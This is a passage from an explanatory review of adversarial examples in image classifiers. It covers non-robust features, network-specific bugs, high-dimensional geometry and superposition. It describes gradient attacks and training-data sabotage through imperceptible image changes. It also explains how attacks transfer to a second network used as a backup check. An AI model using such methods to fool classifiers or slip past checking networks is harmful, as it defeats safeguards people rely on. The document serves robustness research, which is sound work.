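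Later tests found much less robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on such images and tested it with Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. Its accuracy was only 12.37 percent under perturbations of up to 4/255 in the maximum norm. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured 2.0 percent at 8/255, compared with 61.6 percent for the adversarially trained network that had served as the filter. They found signs that the new network had learned non-robust features again from the rebuilt images. The experiment therefore shows that the data affect robustness, but it doesn't show that filtering can permanently remove non-robust features from a dataset.

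### Images that look mislabeled

In the other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the fragile patterns and made the visible content misleading. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a wrong class t and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network classify the image as t, limiting the change to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. They then labeled the altered image t. To a person, the new training set looked like normal photographs with wrong labels.

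One version used a random target class t for each image, so the visible content was almost unrelated to the label. The other always used the next class in the list, so every picture of a cat, for example, had the label "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes in this second version would misclassify nearly every normal image.

New networks trained on these sets nevertheless classified 63.3 percent of the original test images correctly in the random version and 43.7 percent in the shifted version. Guessing would give 10 percent. On a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal, the figures were 87.9 and 64.4 percent. These figures are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the set's 203 original classes.

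Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, this time attacking an adversarially trained network. Small changes to an image barely affect such a network's predictions, so these changes should add few useful patterns.

| Network attacked to make the images | Random labels: test accuracy | Shifted labels: test accuracy | Shifted labels: agreement with the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
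| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The shifted version is the best evidence for the theory. The new network could have learned that cat shapes mean "deer", and it mostly learned this kind of rule when the changes contained little useful information. When the changes came from an ordinary network, the new network relied more on the invisible patterns, which predicted the true classes of unaltered photographs.

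### A model with two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a simple case mathematically. Each example comes from one of two Gaussian distributions, centered at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the data spread out. The most accurate classifier classifies x by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. When the coordinates are independent, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

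Suppose there are two coordinates. In class 1, the first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In class −1, the means have the opposite signs. The weights are 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. Adding the second coordinate raises the classifier's accuracy from 84.1 percent to 98.7 percent. But a typical member of class 1 has a score of 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and a change of only 0.125, almost all of it in the second coordinate, reduces that score to zero.

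The attacker and the classifier measure distance differently here. The attacker's budget treats a change of 0.1 the same way in either coordinate, whereas the classifier in effect compares each change with how much the data vary in that direction. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. (Their attacker tries to make examples improbable under the learned distributions, rather than to flip labels.)

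They also calculated what adversarial training would learn. The means stay the same, but each variance v becomes

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. This solves a slightly relaxed problem that approaches the original one as the number of coordinates increases. In the example, λ = 10 corresponds to attacks of size about 0.3. The second variance then rises from 0.0025 to about 0.117, and its weight falls from 40 to 0.85. Ordinary accuracy drops from 98.7 to 86.4 percent, but accuracy under the worst change of size 0.3 rises from 0.1 to about 75 percent.

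This example is consistent with the linear account, because the classifier is linear and fails in its steepest direction. It also gives a reason why that direction is steep, since a large weight there helps the classifier fit the data.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using any pattern that other networks have learned.

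Nakkiran trained one network on CIFAR-10 as the target, and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. An ordinary attack lowers the target's loss for the wrong class. To find changes that fooled only the target, his attack also lowered the ten other networks' average loss for the correct class. He then tested the altered images on a freshly trained network and repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

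| Attack | Fools the target | Same wrong label from a fresh network | Trained on the images: test accuracy | Trained on the images: agreement with the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

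Nakkiran's adversarial images fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. So the target network had weaknesses of its own as well as ones it shared with others.

Nakkiran also built a problem with no non-robust features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Bubeck and Sellke's law also ties steepness to fitting noisy labels, an effect this experiment shows clearly.

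Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed that some useful features are fragile, so networks would remain vulnerable even if every bug were fixed. They also thought the new results supported their theory, because the attacks that did not transfer were the ones from which networks learned nothing. Both points seem right, though the title of their original paper encouraged the misunderstanding.

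Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty because every dataset has such features. For example, the score of Tanay and Griffin's tilted classifier, x₁ + 10x₂, counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though x₂ is always 0 in the data and carries no information. Goh (2019) made a similar point in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* about features that combine a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one.

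The shifted-label experiment can distinguish these cases even though the definition doesn't. An attack on the tilted classifier would mostly change x₂, so x₁ would always be paired with the wrong label in the new training data. A classifier trained on that data would misclassify every ordinary example, because x₂ is 0 there and it could use only x₁. The networks in the real experiment classified 43.7 percent correctly, so the attacks must have changed something informative.

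### Leaked features and copied networks

A small change can also make a robust feature correlate slightly with the assigned label. Suppose that a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can move it by 0.1. If the labels are assigned at random, the feature's average product with the label is 0 before the attack. The attack moves the feature towards the assigned label on every image, so the average rises to 0.1, and a network might learn the feature from that weak correlation.

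In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh tested how much this mattered by training a linear classifier on the two mislabeled sets using only ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set was 23.5 percent after training on random labels, but only 6.81 percent after training on shifted ones. Some of the 63.3 percent accuracy in the random version may therefore come from robust features. The shifted version doesn't have this problem, because its robust features point to the wrong class and a change of 0.1 can't reverse that.

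Eric Wallace, another commenter, suspected that the new network was copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that networks of different designs also learned from the images, so the new network could not be copying the old one's weights. If it was copying features, that was what they had hypothesized, and the features had to be useful on real images for the new network to classify those images. Nakkiran's images are a good test of this. The original network agreed with their labels almost as consistently, but a new network learned nothing useful from them.

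Nakkiran also noticed that the shifted-label result implies a way to sabotage training. If an attacker keeps the labels correct and changes only the images, by the same Euclidean distance of 0.5, the trained network should by symmetry predict the previous class in the list 43.7 percent of the time. Changing each training image by an amount too small to see would then produce a very different learned function.

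### Features and bugs at different budgets

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often ordinary attacks exploit each kind of weakness. They trained four extra copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights. For each successful attack on the original, they measured how far the copies' average output moved, relative to the usual difference between normal images of the two classes. If it moved by less than a tenth of that difference, the attack had mostly exploited a bug in the original network.

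By this measure, 64.3 percent of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 were bugs. The share fell to 39.6 percent at 3/255, 14.5 percent at 5/255 and 0.2 percent at 8/255. Yet Nakkiran's attack found a bug for nearly every image at 8/255, so bugs still exist at larger budgets. Ordinary attacks find fewer of them because the gradient tends to lead to the shared patterns once the budget is large enough to reverse those patterns.

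The measure counts whatever fools several networks as a feature of the data, but networks of the same design could also share a bug, so Crawford and colleagues checked it in other ways. Shifted-label training gave 33.4 percent accuracy with ordinary attacks and 7.8 percent with attacks that avoided the copies. They also slightly cropped, rotated and recolored the altered images. After these changes, 95.1 percent of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label, while 85.7 percent of those that avoided the copies went back to the correct one.

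Sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flat minima, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 percent. But the average change needed to reverse a shared feature stayed at 0.013 per pixel, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Making a network less sensitive to changes in its weights therefore removed some weaknesses specific to that network but left those it had learned from the data.

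### Other training objectives

Li and colleagues doubted that patterns invisible to people could be real features. They reasoned that a real feature should help with any kind of learning, as edges and colors do, and tested this with three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognize two altered versions of one image as the same, masked image modeling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. With each method, they trained networks on images rebuilt using either a robust or an ordinary network as a filter, then added a linear classifier.

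On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, ordinary training with labels on the non-robust images reached 64.5 percent of its accuracy on normal images, while diffusion reached only 14.1 percent. On the robust images, training with labels reached 88.0 percent and diffusion 86.1 percent. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives.

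Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class. The comparison is weak because Ilyas's patterns helped networks classify normal photographs, which don't contain planted marks. The training objective may also explain much of the result. A network trained to reconstruct pixels gains little from a pattern that changes each pixel by about 1 percent, even if that pattern reveals the class.

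Still, the findings limit the non-robust features theory. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also cites them as a problem for the theory outside supervised learning. The data may contain the patterns, but the training objective partly determines whether a network comes to depend on them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) instead attributes the mislabeled-image result to interference between useful features that share directions inside the network.

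### Steepness that improves accuracy

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, much of the steepness near ordinary images exists because it makes networks more accurate. In that case, better training on the same data is unlikely to make networks fail gracefully, because a network that learns more of what predicts the label will also learn more fragile patterns.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found the same trade-off in five sets of medical images. On tissue slides, a network trained on mislabeled adversarial images reached 59.24 percent accuracy, averaged over the classes, compared with 11 percent for guessing. They used random labels, so robust features may have contributed, as Goh warned. Their comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained networks doesn't depend on that experiment.

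| Images and training | Normal test images | Average over blur, noise and similar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The ordinary networks lost most of their accuracy on blurred or noisy images, even though nobody chose the blur or noise to fool them. This weakens the case for graceful failure more than another successful attack would, because hospitals do encounter blurry scans. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, though, the adversarially trained network did not do best on the altered images. Mouton and colleagues also used small images and artificial distortions, and they did not test whether training on the distortions would narrow the gap, as it might have.

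Fragile patterns may even cause errors on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The robust network misclassified 5,002 photographs that the ordinary one got right, and the reverse happened on 2,140. When they removed the finest detail from those 2,140, the ordinary network classified 31.8 percent of them correctly.

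Some of that recovery would happen anyway, because the ordinary network started with no correct answers on this group and could only improve. Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail from these photographs onto others, and the network gave those the same wrong label only 0.17 percent of the time. Whatever misled the network depended on the rest of the picture, so it was not an independent pattern like those in Ilyas's theory.

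### A second network as a backup

Suppose an image classifier guards against errors by accepting a label only when two separately trained networks agree. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary attacks on one network gave a newly trained network the same wrong label 52.1 percent of the time in the maximum norm and 82.5 percent in the Euclidean norm, so the classifier would accept those wrong labels. Attacks that exploited one network's bugs transferred less than 2 percent of the time, so the second network would catch almost all of them.

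Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples made for one network can fool another because the two networks share features. If both learn the same fragile pattern from the same kind of data, reversing that pattern fools both. To test this, they trained five network designs on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

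A backup network's vulnerability to attacks made on the first network depends on how closely the two resemble each other. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made on ordinarily trained networks transfer strongly between closely related networks but less readily across different designs. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer was strongly associated with shared pretraining, in which developers adapt the same previously trained model to a new task. Li and colleagues' results suggest choosing a backup trained with a different objective.

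Training both networks to be robust can make their remaining failures more alike. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), adversarially trained networks were sensitive to similar parts of an image even when their designs differed, and attacks transferred between them more than between ordinary networks. Each robust network is still harder to fool than an ordinary one, but the second adds less protection than its separate training would suggest.

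### A fault in the data or in the learner

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on what adversarial examples imply for AI alignment, Zack Davis draws a hopeful conclusion from the theory. Two programs written hastily to pass the same tests will have bugs wherever the tests don't reach, but they are unlikely to have the same bug. Failures shared across networks therefore suggest to him that gradient descent is "too smart" rather than "too dumb". It found real patterns that the people who chose the data never specified it should ignore. They might correct this with a better specification, for instance by training on altered images with the correct labels. Davis also accepts that high-dimensional geometry plays a part, and he doesn't claim that anyone has solved the problem.

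*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, likewise concludes that these features are not just a result of overfitting. It mentions an experiment in which people did well above chance at guessing which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. People may therefore be able to recognize at least some of what networks detect, even if it first appears unfamiliar.

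Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, was less reassured in a comment on Davis's essay. He thought networks rely too heavily on fine detail, which suggests they generalize differently from people. He also thought they handle conflicting evidence badly, giving a confident answer when the fine detail points to one class and the overall shape to another. Adversarial training seemed to him to treat the symptoms by making networks rely less on particular features.

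The Gaussian example shows what is right in both views. A typical member of class 1 has coordinates 1 and 0.1. If the second is changed to −0.1, the classifier gives class −1 a probability of 99.75 percent. This is the correct answer for untampered data, because the first coordinate is 2 standard deviations from the average of class −1, while the second is 4 from the average of class 1. In that sense Davis is right that the learner worked correctly. But the altered point fits neither class well, and a person who saw such a conflict might suspect that something was wrong. The classifier can't detect the problem, because it treats every input as a member of one of the two classes it has learned.

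Dai's first point is less well supported. Another commenter replied that larger models don't overemphasize fine detail, and that the problem seemed specific to convolutional networks. The mislabeled-image experiments also don't show a fixed preference. When Ilyas and colleagues set invisible patterns against visible shapes, the new network mostly followed the invisible patterns, but with Nakkiran's maximum-norm attacks it mostly followed the shapes.

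Davis's remedy also requires someone to decide which changes to an image should not change its label. This is easy for small changes to a photograph of a truck. But Dai was thinking of a powerful AI that searches for situations it rates as good. In that case, nobody can list the possible changes in advance, and people may not know the right labels themselves.

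## Explanations from geometry and from features that share directions

The explanations so far are that networks are nearly linear or that their training data contains fragile patterns. Some researchers instead attribute adversarial examples to high-dimensional space, where almost every point can lie close to an error even if errors are extremely rare. Others attribute them to the way networks store information, because a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions only if the features share directions.

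### Errors on two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a synthetic problem in which a classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on. Each point is a list of 500 numbers, and the spheres have the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. Checking whether a point's distance from the center is above, say, 1.15 is enough to classify every point correctly.

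They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 rectifiers on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, returning each point to its own sphere after every step so that its correct label never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

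The errors can be both rare and close because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever way the equator is drawn. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. If a classifier gets 1 percent of the inner sphere wrong, the errors are as far as possible from everything else when they all lie in a single cap around one pole. That cap contains every point whose first coordinate is more than 2.33 standard deviations above 0, which is 0.104. A typical point has a first coordinate near 0, so it is only about 0.1 from the cap. On a circle, an arc of errors covering 1 percent of the circumference is about 1.3 away from a random point on average.

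Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten million only raises this limit from 0.10 to 0.23. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to its errors was close to the limit. The networks had therefore not put their errors in especially bad places. In this problem, the only way to move the errors much farther away is to make fewer of them.

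### Training away from a perfect solution

One of the three designs can solve the problem exactly. It squares weighted sums of the inputs and adds up the results, so after a suitable rotation of the axes it answers "outer" whenever

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's depend on the weights. The classifier is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, the network reached such a solution. With a million examples, 325 of the 500 α's ended up outside the range, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million test points. For a random point, the effects of α's that are too high and too low largely cancel over 500 coordinates. The answer is therefore almost always right if the average α is near the middle of the range and the α's don't vary too much. An attacker finds errors by moving the point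 towards coordinates whose α is wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues then started this network at a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss kept falling, because greater confidence lowers the loss even when every answer is already right. But the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. This counts against inferring good behavior across inputs from gradual training, since gradient descent improved the average loss in small steps while introducing adversarial examples into a network that had none.

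A classifier for the two spheres can be robust. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust method that links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, so they form one dense cluster. Points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 from each other and 1.64 from the inner points, so they stay unlinked.

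Handwritten digits allow even more robustness. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1 percent of MNIST digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network that misclassified 0.7 percent of digits, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Digits vary far more in some directions than in others, and a set of errors at the far end of a high-variance direction can be both fairly large and far from most digits. A different set, cut across a low-variance direction, contained only 0.01 percent of the digits but was 0.084 away on average. The error rate alone therefore can't explain why real digit classifiers are so easy to fool. It also matters where the errors lie, as Tanay and Griffin suggested with their tilted boundaries.

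### When classes fill the space

Other theorems apply even to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary inputs. They use concentration of measure, the tendency of nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional set to lie close to any large part of it. If half of a 500-dimensional sphere of radius 1 is red, in any pattern, at least 99.997 percent of the sphere lies within 0.2 of a red point. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) mentions similar results for the ball and the cube.

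Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to images, treating each one as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Suppose that a classifier gives a class no more than half of the cube. Then a random image from that class is either misclassified already or within a Euclidean distance ε of another label, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

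Here U is the class's highest density, relative to images spread evenly over the whole cube. (The published theorem has a typo in the exponent, which a later paper corrected.) For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and with ε = 3 the exceptions are about three in a hundred trillion. Two random images of CIFAR-10 size are about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 3 is fairly small.

This result depends heavily on U. If every color value in a class stays within half of its possible range, U is at least 2^3072, or about 10^925. The bound then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is larger than the distance between two random images. Real photographs are much more restricted than this example class, since neighboring pixels nearly always have similar colors.

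Shafahi and colleagues tested whether dimension matters by itself. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with photographs. They proved that this enlargement doesn't reduce the best possible robustness, because doubling the width of the images doubles the distance an attacker must move them. Adversarially trained classifiers were consistent with this, but ordinarily trained ones became much easier to fool on larger digits, so the added weakness came from training. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about as many input values. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, which they attributed to the photographs' greater variety.

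### Sharper images, easier attacks

Enlarging digits by copying pixels adds no information, so enlarged digits are a poor model of sharper photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. Their three datasets were photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator. For each dataset and size, they trained each of four network designs four times, once with adversarial training, once with each of two filters meant to clean the images, and once with no defense, for a total of 192 networks.

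They first checked whether real images meet the assumption of the concentration theorems. For each class, they measured the smallest box that contained all its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. If λ is above zero and doesn't shrink as n grows, the class occupies an exponentially small part of the cube. For the seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at a width of 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 pixels.

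These values make the bound useless. It can guarantee adversarial examples only if the mean squared change per color value is more than about λ/π, which is 0.93 at a width of 96 pixels. Even turning an all-black image white gives a mean squared change of only 1. The estimates of λ are rough, because the researchers had to add about a hundred altered copies of each seed photograph to get enough data, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the bound to be useful. But the small volumes don't prove that a robust classifier exists, since two tiny classes can still lie next to each other.

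The researchers then attacked each network and found the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives these values for the most robust network at each size, converted into brightness steps out of 255 and into Euclidean distance.

| Images | Steps per value, 64 pixels | Steps per value, 400 pixels | Fall in mean squared change | Euclidean distance, 64 pixels | Euclidean distance, 400 pixels |
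|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | 2.1 | 0.4 | 23 times | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks on higher-resolution images therefore need smaller changes to each pixel, even against networks trained to resist them. The total Euclidean distance rises, but much less than the size of the images. The mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if the necessary Euclidean distance had stayed constant, as in the theorems for evenly spread data. The √d growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived implies the same fall. The observed falls are smaller than this but still substantial, whereas enlarged digits in principle allow no fall at all.

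Dimension may not be the only cause even here. Shrinking a photograph also removes fine detail, so the larger images contain more of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. The fall was steepest for AI-generated images, where the clues to the right answer are probably faintest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

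They also studied attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. In the theory for evenly spread data, an attacker who wants a label that covers only a thousandth of the cube has to move at most about 1.5 units farther, whatever the size of the image. In the experiments with 400-pixel images, aiming for a chosen label raised the necessary mean squared change by a factor of 2.2 to 3.9 on average. An attacker can therefore usually choose the wrong label by making a modestly larger change to the image.

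### Features that share directions

A different explanation starts inside the network. Many researchers think that each layer represents a feature, such as "striped" or "is in French", as a direction in the space of its activations. (Here a feature means something the network represents, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used the word for any function of the pixels.) If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's activations are

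h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M.

Later layers can read the strength of feature j by projecting h onto its direction:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every i other than j.

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the others. Features don't interfere if their directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m such directions. If it stores more than m features, some of them must overlap, which is called superposition. This is common. For example, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that the image network ResNet-18 computes the scores of 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers.

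Superposition works well on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√512, or 0.044. If 20 features are active with a strength of 1, their contributions to another feature's reading have mixed signs and add up to only about 0.2, which a network can learn to ignore. An attacker can choose the signs, and changing 1,000 features by only 0.1 each, always in the direction that raises the reading, adds about 3.5 to it. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels. The attacker still has to find a small change to the pixels that moves so many features at once, and this arithmetic doesn't guarantee that one exists.

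### Changing the amount of interference

Gorton and Lewis tested this in August 2025 on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and try to reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often features were active in the data, because a network packs features together more tightly when each is rarely active. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and with one type of attack the correlation was about 0.99. But vulnerability dropped for a while when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

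In the reverse experiment, adversarial training made the networks robust and reduced superposition. Ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones.

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could always calculate the correct label, even after an attack. Each input lists several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the highest total. The network has to pass this information through a layer of m units. When m equaled k, the network represented each class with its own direction, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any budget they tried. When there were more classes than units, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell sharply.

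| Size of the layer | One class per unit | Two classes per unit | Three classes per unit | Four classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five units | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder in other ways, which could explain part of the fall. But a network with ten classes in five units kept 87.2 percent of its answers right, while one with only eight classes in two units kept 11.1 percent, so compression must account for much of the difference.

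Interference can also explain why attacks transfer. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When the evidence followed a strong common pattern, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98 percent transferred. This fits the idea that networks share weaknesses because of something in their data, but here the shared weakness is the arrangement of useful features rather than a fragile pattern in the pixels.

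The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. With 2 units in that layer, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack affected the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 units, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16. But widening the layer barely improved robust accuracy, from 11.5 to 13.8 percent at a small attack budget of 2/255. The wider network also classified many more ordinary images correctly, so the share of its correct answers that survived an attack fell from about 20 to 15 percent. Interference in the last layer therefore affects the form of an attack but isn't the main reason attacks on these classifiers succeed. Superposition in earlier layers might still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition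 is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they compared ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into separate features, on each network. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition but doesn't measure it. Attacks with many steps also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of an ordinary network from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts. But the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, raised it only to 128, even though one step is often enough to fool an ordinary network. So an attack probably doesn't need to activate many extra features to succeed.

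### The size of a class region

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. If this set takes up enough of input space, every image is close to it, including images that look nothing like the class.

They took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and defined the region of a class as all images to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample the region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient uphill until the probability passed 0.9. They then measured how many dimensions the samples varied in. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

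(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. The other measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In 20 dimensions the second-nearest neighbor is typically 3.5 percent farther than the nearest, but in 500 dimensions it is only about 0.14 percent farther. This method underestimates the dimension when it is high, unless the number of samples is enormous.

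| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Region of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Region of the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues' main comparison is between 3,060 dimensions and about 20, with one number taken from each column. The gap is very large on either measure, and just as large on ImageNet, where the regions of an ordinary network had at least 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using a string of random letters as the text. The region for this string had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

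To show why dimension should matter, they modeled a region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space with D. The average squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius and the second term is zero if R is larger than √(d/6). Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, which is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid has a squared distance of about 500. In their simulations this fell to about 50 for ellipsoids with all 3,072 dimensions.

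The formula also shows that having many dimensions isn't enough to bring a region close to a random image. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but a random image is still about 21.6 away from it. The model also puts adversarial examples farther away than real ones are. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per color value allows at most 1.7.

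They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions that had fewer dimensions and were farther from random images. The average squared distance was about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions and fell towards zero for those with the most. Starting from photographs instead of random images gave slightly smaller distances but the same trend. In one network with 71 percent robust accuracy, the regions for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of only 80 to 140. Samples from these regions looked recognizably like those animals, while samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

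This correlation is partly built into the method. The samples start as random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise and their participation ratio stays close to 3,072. The high ratio is then another sign that the region is close to random images, and can't independently explain that closeness. The cutoff of 0.9 also affects the comparison. Robust networks usually give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, so the cutoff selects images that are unusually extreme for them but ordinary for a standard network.

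The comparison with photographs is also somewhat unfair. People would recognize a cat in many images that no camera would produce, such as a photograph with speckle added, so the set of images that people would call cats has far more than 20 dimensions. Still, nobody would mistake noise for a bedroom, so the CLIP result does show a difference from human vision.

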